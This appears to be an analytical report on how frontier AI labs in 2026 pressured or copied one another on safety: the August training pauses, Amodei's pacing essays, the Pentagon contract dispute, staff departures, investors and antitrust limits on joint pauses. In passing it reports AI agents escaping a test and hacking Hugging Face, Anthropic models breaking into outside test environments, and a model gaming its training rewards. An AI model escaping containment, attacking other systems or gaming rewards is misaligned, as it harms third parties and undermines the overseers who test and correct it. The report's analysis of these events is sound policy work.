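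### What Anthropic stopped, and when

On 14 August, a week after the Astra announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its training pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

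On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused work. It had stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to Reuters, and had briefly stopped its own. It had also halted its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model trains, for "several weeks". Most of this training had restarted by then, but some environments still needed human review.

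Anthropic gave no start date for the training pause either, but its account limits when the pause could have begun. If "several weeks" meant three and the pause had mostly ended by 31 August, it began by about 10 August. If the pause lasted only two weeks, it began by 17 August, the day before OpenAI's announcement, so it was very unlikely to be a response to that announcement. It could still have been a response to OpenAI's news about Astra on 7 August, or to something Anthropic's researchers had heard privately from friends at OpenAI.

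These dates make Anthropic's statement of 14 August look odd, since it had probably already paused some training when it said that no pause was needed. The statement and the pause are just about compatible, because Anthropic had said that it didn't have to stop developing its most capable models, whereas it stopped a group of risky environments and tests. But anyone following the news in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

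Anthropic had also interrupted training earlier in the year, when it had no rival's pause to copy. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic had strong reason to look careful when it gave this account, but the account is detailed and suggests that the company was willing to slow some work down without outside encouragement.

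| What the lab stopped | For how long | Probable start | Who outside the lab could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models running code or using the internet in research | Varied; many Astra jobs still on hold on 18 August | Late July | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks | By 4 August | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Not stated | Nobody named |
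| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | About 7 August | The White House knew of the planned delay |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Late July or August | The organisations that ran the tests |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | By mid-August | Nobody named |

Outside verification is the weak point of all these pauses. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named an outsider who had confirmed that any training had stopped. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, but to examine the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic was planning a similar review by METR of its own incidents.

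Liu reports that some internet users were suspicious of OpenAI's announcement, because a lab could cite safety as the reason for pausing a training run that was simply going badly, and outsiders could not tell. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would still have to consider the possibility. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

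### Why did they stop?

After both companies disclosed their pauses, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" Nolan reports that others in the industry also saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

The letter came before the announcements, but that is only weak evidence that it caused the pauses. OpenAI's first stop almost certainly preceded the letter, and Nolan writes that the hacking incidents prompted the letter, so the incidents may have caused both the letter and the pauses.

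A rough comparison with other labs counts somewhat against the letter as the cause of the pauses. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed it too, yet by 2 September only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed a training pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with the argument by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. The comparison isn't decisive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also the companies that had endorsed the letter, and another lab could have paused without telling anyone, as Anthropic did for weeks.

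The incidents are the best explanation for the pauses, because each company stopped the kind of activity that had gone wrong. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company, so it stopped running models that could execute code or reach the internet. Anthropic's incidents had happened in an outside organisation's test environment, so it stopped outside tests. A lab responding to a letter about the speed of AI progress would more likely have slowed something broader.

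OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the hack had shown how urgent they were. But in its own post, OpenAI named the hack as one of the two developments behind the slowdown and dated the first stop to the days immediately after it.

The other development was Astra, and OpenAI's framework explains the company's response to it well. The framework had committed OpenAI to slow down at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI slowed down on the day it said Astra might have reached that threshold. The framework explains the two-week pause less well if it had begun by 4 August, although OpenAI's staff may have seen worrying results before the company reached a formal conclusion.

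If the framework slowed Astra, rivals may deserve some indirect credit. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic published one, possibly following its example. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Six months later, OpenAI kept a similar promise that it might never have made without Anthropic. This is speculative, but peer pressure is more likely to have contributed this way than through the letter.

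Politicians were also pressing the companies. Altman was on Capitol Hill the day after the letter came out, and the White House was working on a process for testing models before release. Around the time of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). A company under that pressure benefits from announcing a pause, which could explain why OpenAI publicized its pause on 18 August. Political pressure does less to explain why engineers had already cut models off from the internet in July.

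Several safety leaders had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no training pause.

The companies' plans to go public could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. Investors might avoid a company whose models attack strangers, but they also want it to keep up with its competitors. OpenAI was already under pressure to keep up. Liu reports that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. A company that far behind has good commercial reasons not to stop training, so OpenAI probably thought the safety problem was serious, or that ignoring it would hurt its business more than pausing would.

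### What rivals did contribute

OpenAI did influence Anthropic that summer, though through a disclosure rather than criticism. Anthropic says that the disclosure, on 21 July, prompted it to search its own test records. The search turned up the three break-ins, which led to Anthropic's pauses. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have found the break-ins for some time, because it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, after the fact.

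Anthropic had learned that a certain kind of accident was possible, and it checked whether the same thing had happened at Anthropic. This isn't quite peer pressure, because OpenAI hadn't asked it for anything, and it would have had reason to check even if it had expected no blame for not checking. Anthropic then went further than OpenAI and publicly encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

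OpenAI's announcement of 18 August may also have led Anthropic to be more open about its pauses. Anthropic had been explaining why it didn't need to stop, but thirteen days after the announcement it published a long list of everything it had stopped since February. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to show which took safety more seriously. Anthropic may have meant to publish an account of the incidents anyway, since it was still analysing them. But the praise OpenAI had won for pausing made it less risky for Anthropic to admit its own pauses, and gave it a reason to do so.

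Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was among those who praised the company. She argued that pacing could mean a lab giving itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and didn't have to mean a delay of fixed length. By that definition the August pauses count as pacing, but each lab sets its own standard and decides when it has met it.

### Rivals answer Amodei in September

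On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of the other big labs answered the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

- 10 a.m. in New York: Amodei's essay appears.
- About 11 a.m.: Musk quotes it on X and adds "Dario is right".
- 12:30 p.m.: Altman writes that he agrees "we need to pace the frontier".
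- 7 p.m.: Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, calls the direction "correct" but says that the details "need working through".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing pace. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face hack had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically, and he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He called it a mistake to treat the hack as one company's failure, and thought every frontier lab should act as if the hack had happened to it.

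He had opposed a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers could now study models that deceived people and cheated. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he wasn't asking anyone to halt training altogether.

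His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law made that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, but it did so whatever its rivals decided, whereas its June offer to slow down had depended on others doing the same.

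OpenAI promised to match that part. Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and said his company would do the same, and that it needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the clearest example of matching in the episode, because the practice was specific, a rival had just adopted it, and OpenAI promised to follow almost at once. A promise is still less than a change in conduct, but Anthropic's evaluators have been working in its offices since October, so OpenAI's arrangements can now be compared with Anthropic's.

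None of the other replies, including Musk's, committed anyone to anything. Musk's agreement with the essay was the most surprising, since Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who saw no chance of a pause, had thought Musk would never slow down.

The essay also probably changed few minds. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, points out that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. All the companies were under the same political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not go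 public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Four competitors may have agreed on the same day more because of pressure from Congress than because Amodei persuaded them.

Amodei's position made some people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's pace tends to keep the leader in front. Karpf thought Amodei's concern might well be genuine, but he didn't think the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal had been a bid to capture the regulators, or an election stunt.

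Amodei had already limited how much of a slowdown he would support. He warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Nobody can measure that lead exactly, so a lab that wanted to keep going could nearly always argue that the lead was too small to allow a pause.

### What the labs have done since

OpenAI decided around the beginning of September that Astra was indeed Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In *Path to Astra*, it said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered good enough for release. It restricted access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools and promised a version for general use soon. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned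 that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Anthropic had handled Mythos, its own most capable hacking model, similarly, releasing a safer version in June and calling the release deliberately conservative. OpenAI may have learned from this, but its own framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model anyway.

The delay lasted weeks, and neither company stopped releasing models. By 1 December, Gray Swan's public tests included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

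The labs have been slower to agree with one another. Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how difficult pacing was, and how much harder it would be to get every frontier lab to agree on a method.

Anthropic then took two more steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei revealed a training delay in a second essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic is postponing its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei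 wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

The six-week delay is more substantial than the August pauses. It puts off a major stage of development at a company with strong competitors, and Amodei presented it as a voluntary first step toward the rules he wants, whereas the August pauses were for repairs after an accident. Outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started, or whether it would have been ready in November. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell, a possible check that the August pauses lacked.

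The 14-day wait, which Amodei called a small first step, will probably slow Anthropic very little, because it can keep using its older models in the meantime. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, and a new one arrives every 60 days, Anthropic would do the equivalent of 60 × 1.2 = 72 days of research at the old speed without the wait, and 14 + 46 × 1.2 = 69.2 with it. It would lose less than three days of research at the old speed per model. If each new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose the full 14.

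Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the slowdown was far too small. He had once compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop. After reading the second essay, he said in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

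In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more generally to leading by example. Amodei accepts that a safety-minded lab has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the tradeoff has been worth it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that getting other labs to match them is worth speeding up the field.

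Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he has moved somewhat away from Anthropic's June argument that a lab achieves little by pausing alone. No lab had announced a delay to its next model's pretraining before Anthropic did, so Anthropic wasn't matching a rival. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind now postpones a training run it was ready to start, with no new accident or legal deadline to explain the delay, that would be much better evidence of peer pressure than anything that happened in August.

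## Do employees, customers and investors make criticism costly?

A frontier lab can ignore its rivals' criticism unless the people it depends on take the critics' side. Many customers did so in early 2026, when OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract hours after Anthropic had refused one, and OpenAI tightened its terms within three days. But that dispute concerned military use more than technical safety. There is much less evidence that customers, staff or investors have penalized a lab for poor safety testing, and some of them have applied pressure in the opposite direction.

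### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model the military used in its most sensitive work. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials replied that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush into autonomous weapons, but that a private company shouldn't dictate how the government used AI.

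OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, at first seemed to be on its side. On 26 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had the same "main red lines" and that this was now "an issue for the whole industry", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google were meanwhile signing an open letter that urged their bosses to resist the Pentagon. The letter eventually drew nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

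Anthropic's talks collapsed the next day, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", but argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its safeguards were better than those in Anthropic's original contract. The models would run only in the cloud, under OpenAI's safety systems, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

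In a memo that leaked, Amodei told his employees this was "safety theater" and described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's staff "gullible", which annoyed people who had been sympathetic to Anthropic, since many of those staff had signed letters supporting its position. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the tone. Insulting a rival's employees is a poor tactic when they are the people best placed to persuade the company to change course.

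More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, still filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor, so their support was more credible than Amodei's attack.

### What customers did

The app analytics firm Sensor Tower measured the reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that on Saturday 28 February, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones at almost four times the previous day's rate. Over the first four days, removals averaged three times their usual level. Claude's daily downloads in the United States doubled in two days, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

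Some of these figures are less dramatic than they look. ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they had jumped by 14% on the Friday, so they were about 1% below Thursday's level on Saturday and 6% below it on Sunday. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only about 2% lower than a week earlier. Claude had also been climbing Apple's American chart before the talks collapsed. It rose from 124th on 28 January to first on 28 February, and most of that climb had happened by 22 February.

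The change lasted for at least two months. Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimates each chatbot's share of the people who use such apps on a given day. The March figures come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and the others from the next month's edition, in which Apptopia covers the American market:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
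| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Claude clearly kept most of its new users. It is harder to say how many users ChatGPT lost because of the Pentagon deal, since its share had been falling since well before then. Its share was almost 52% in September 2025 and fell by about 1.7 points a month up to January. At that rate, it would have been about 40% in April, only two points higher than it actually was. This crude estimate suggests that the deal sped up the existing decline.

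Uninstalls of ChatGPT were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower figures quoted by Futurism. Users' anger seems to have faded, though yearly comparisons also reflect growth in the number of people who have the app.

Customers were not rewarding caution in general. In the same week the talks collapsed, Anthropic loosened its safety framework and dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and its downloads doubled anyway. Most people can understand an objection to government surveillance more easily than a revised safety framework, which few will read. A lab that wants customers to punish a rival for skipping a safety test would have to explain much more.

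Labs can also lose customers over safeguards. In September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic was promising customers fewer interruptions. Anthropic said its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The drop may just reflect more accurate filters, but customers will like it even if it comes from weaker safeguards.

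### Did OpenAI change its terms?

OpenAI's original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't mention data that anyone can buy from brokers, such as people's locations and browsing histories. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's models.

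The backlash very probably caused this change. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that Altman himself asked the Pentagon to rework the days-old contract and told his employees that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Few other episodes among AI labs offer such good evidence that criticism worked.

Anthropic's share of the credit is less certain, because users, journalists and OpenAI's own staff were also complaining. Its refusal probably mattered more than anything Amodei wrote, because it gave people two specific limits to look for in OpenAI's contract. Altman had claimed those limits as his own the day before he made the deal.

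The concession was also partial. The contract still bars the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, though OpenAI argues that such weapons couldn't run on a cloud service anyway. The new surveillance wording covers "intentional" and "deliberate" acts, but American intelligence agencies can already process data about citizens they collected "incidentally". The Intercept (2026) said OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further doubts about how far the company would go along with the government. Outsiders can't check how the military uses the models, so they would struggle to catch a breach.

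Anthropic, meanwhile, suffered for setting the example. The government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). That ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

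Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract. Its revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the whole contract was worth roughly 2% of that. A lab that relied more on government work would have had a much stronger reason to give in.

### Staff who leave

Bad publicity can also drive away a company's workers, a fear that Johnson's study of workplace safety pointed to. Some employees have left AI labs in protest. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

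In 2026, OpenAI also lost several people responsible for safety and ethics. Axios reported that by mid-August they included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed for less than a year; Joshua Achiam, who had once led the "mission alignment" team; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Some or all of them may have left for reasons other than protest.

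Explaining why he left Anthropic in September, Jacob Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. A reputation for caution may attract employees who will resign publicly if they think the company falls short.

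David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

Coxon's resignation drew much public attention, and within days Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. The resignation may have led him to act sooner, but he gave other reasons and Congress was threatening to act, so it is impossible to say how much the resignation contributed.

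On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit. A lab that loses many experienced researchers may have to slow down, and those who leave can speak more freely. Their departure may also make the lab look less responsible to potential recruits.

The main objection is that the employees who resign are those most likely to object from inside. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers would fight a reckless release. If 20 of those 30 resign, only 10 of the remaining 80 would fight it, and managers might find the next reckless release easier to approve.

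Employees have sometimes changed a company's conduct without leaving. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the military, and their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work. Amazon and Microsoft then took it over, so the protest did not change what the military did. Employee pressure has this weakness whenever a competitor is willing to step in.

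A threat to leave may be more useful than leaving, if the lab can do something to keep its staff. If worried researchers will resign whatever the lab does, it has no reason to improve for their sake. A group that promised to stay if the lab admitted outside inspectors, and to leave if it didn't, would have more influence. Andrew Freedman described a threat of this kind when he claimed that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its training pause, but he was an outsider and gave no numbers.

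A few well-known resignations are a poor guide to how strong the threat of researchers leaving is. Better evidence would be how many leave after a safety dispute, compared with normal turnover, and whether they move to more careful labs. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic looks like a reward for caution, but Coxon criticized both companies.

### Investors

There is little evidence that safety criticism has cost any frontier lab funding or lowered its value. The clearest signs of investor pressure come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, during which some investors wanted the company to calm things down, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

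Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company's biggest backers mostly kept quiet. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with the defense secretary, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Semafor. A trade group that included Amazon and Nvidia did write to express concern about the supply-chain label. A joint letter exposes each member to less retaliation than its own statement would.

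Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May despite the dispute. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That growth came partly from demand for its coding tools, and it explains the valuation well enough without assuming that investors paid extra for good behavior.

On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares and listed what it thinks could hurt its investors. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the list takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The risks include failing to keep important staff and developing models too quickly to make them safe. Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could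 affect it, even if its own models did no harm. This shared reputation might give labs a reason to police one another.

These warnings are weak evidence that investors care. A company lists as many risks as it can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one it left out. Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering, but the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, is 50,400 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). SpaceX's shorter list doesn't mean that its AI is safer, since the AI Safety Index gave xAI an F.

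Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company wants to sound normal. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the industry did. However, as Lotz reported, Amodei revealed on 30 November that Anthropic was postponing its next model's pretraining without waiting for its rivals. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic promised investors less caution than it later showed.

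Some investors may even pay less for shares in a cautious lab. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Mowshowitz expects a special share to leave the founders largely in control, so investors who disagree with the company's course would have trouble changing it, though they could still refuse to buy.

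### When caution draws the criticism

Labs that call for caution also face criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and compared an AI regulator to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval while China pressed ahead.

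The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and thought this was feeding opposition to data centres. He also claimed that people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs a competitor of Anthropic, has as much to gain from his warnings about a few companies controlling AI as Anthropic has from its warnings about careless labs.

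Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the case in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated rules. He also argues that restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would push their users to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

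Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest labs and favor smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain size. California's SB 53 supports his claim, because its strictest duties apply only to large developers, and Miller's start-up wouldn't count as one. Miller's argument about open models is stronger, because a large company can release one, and an exemption for small firms would not help it. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, but how much depends on what the tests require.

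He rejected the idea that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason people distrust AI. He thought the more accurate complaint was that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

These attacks don't seem to have hurt Anthropic with ordinary customers, but they came alongside real penalties from the government. While the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic, the official in charge called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex", and the department could cut off the company's contracts. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply-chain label and asked it to offer Anthropic the same terms, but the Pentagon went ahead with the label.

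## What does antitrust law let rival labs say and agree?

A lab that is alone in criticising a rival bears the whole burden of complaining, and a lab that pauses alone may fall behind. Labs could avoid both problems by acting together, but American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. A lab may still criticise a rival, copy its safeguards or lobby alongside it. The legal risk is greatest if labs agree to pause or to shut out a lab that misbehaves, the two acts that would give peer pressure the most force.

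### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Only two or more parties acting together can violate it, so a lab that decides on its own to slow down does not break it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se and won't consider any justification for them. Competitors can therefore defend an agreement by pointing to its benefits only if the court doesn't classify it as one of these kinds.

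A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it did. Suppose several labs illegally agreed to a slowdown that made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less per month to 20 million subscribers for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and any one of the labs could have to pay all of it.

An agreement doesn't have to be written down, or even spoken, but a court won't infer one just because competitors behaved alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. All of them had stayed out, and one chief executive had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory might be profitable but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Plaintiffs need something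 more, such as private meetings, or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors without proof that they had discussed it with one another. A manager of Texas cinemas had sent eight distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose a minimum ticket price on competing cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal, and they largely went along with it.

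The training pauses of August 2026 look more like the telephone case, because break-ins by their own models gave OpenAI and Anthropic each a good reason to pause, regardless of what the other did. Labs may lawfully influence each other, and a lab that slows down because a rival has shamed it hasn't thereby agreed to anything.

### Seven acts, from safest to riskiest

| What the labs do | How an American court would probably treat it | Risk |
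|---|---|---|
| Criticise a rival | No agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply | Very low |
| Match a rival's practice independently | No agreement | Very low |
| Share safety information | Rule of reason | Low for accidents and jailbreaks, higher for launch plans |
| Set a joint safety standard | Rule of reason, if the process is fair | Low to moderate |
| Publicly offer to slow down if others do | Lawful alone, but possible evidence of an agreement if rivals respond | Unsettled |
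| Agree to pause | Possibly illegal per se | High |
| Jointly refuse to deal with a lab | Possibly illegal per se | High |

The order of the last two is debatable. A boycott has an obvious victim with a strong reason to sue, but Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that a pause is the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

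Criticism like that directed at xAI in 2025 is safe under section 1 of the Sherman Act, though a lab that knowingly lied about a rival could be sued for defamation or false advertising. Several labs could probably also sign a truthful joint complaint, as long as each decided for itself how to deal with the offender.

#### Sharing information and setting standards

The antitrust risk depends more on what the labs tell each other than on whether they talk. If Anthropic tells Google about a trick that gets Gemini to explain how to make a nerve agent, Google can fix it and the two compete as before. If Anthropic says it will hold back its next model until March, Google faces less pressure to compete until then. Some information both helps with safety and weakens competition, since a worrying result from an unreleased model also reveals how capable that model is.

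Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that one alliance of companies, which it mocked as the "AI Avengers", risked breaking section 1 by sharing sensitive information and best practices. Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already helps with joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss. However, the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover joint work on safety tests but not a promise to stop training when a model fails them.

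Joint standards are common and usually lawful, but competitors who rig them can violate antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers when experts judge on the merits and the procedure keeps out people with a stake in suppressing competition. A standard written by the leading labs alone, which only they could afford to meet, would invite a similar suit from a smaller developer.

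#### When carmakers agreed to hold safeguards back

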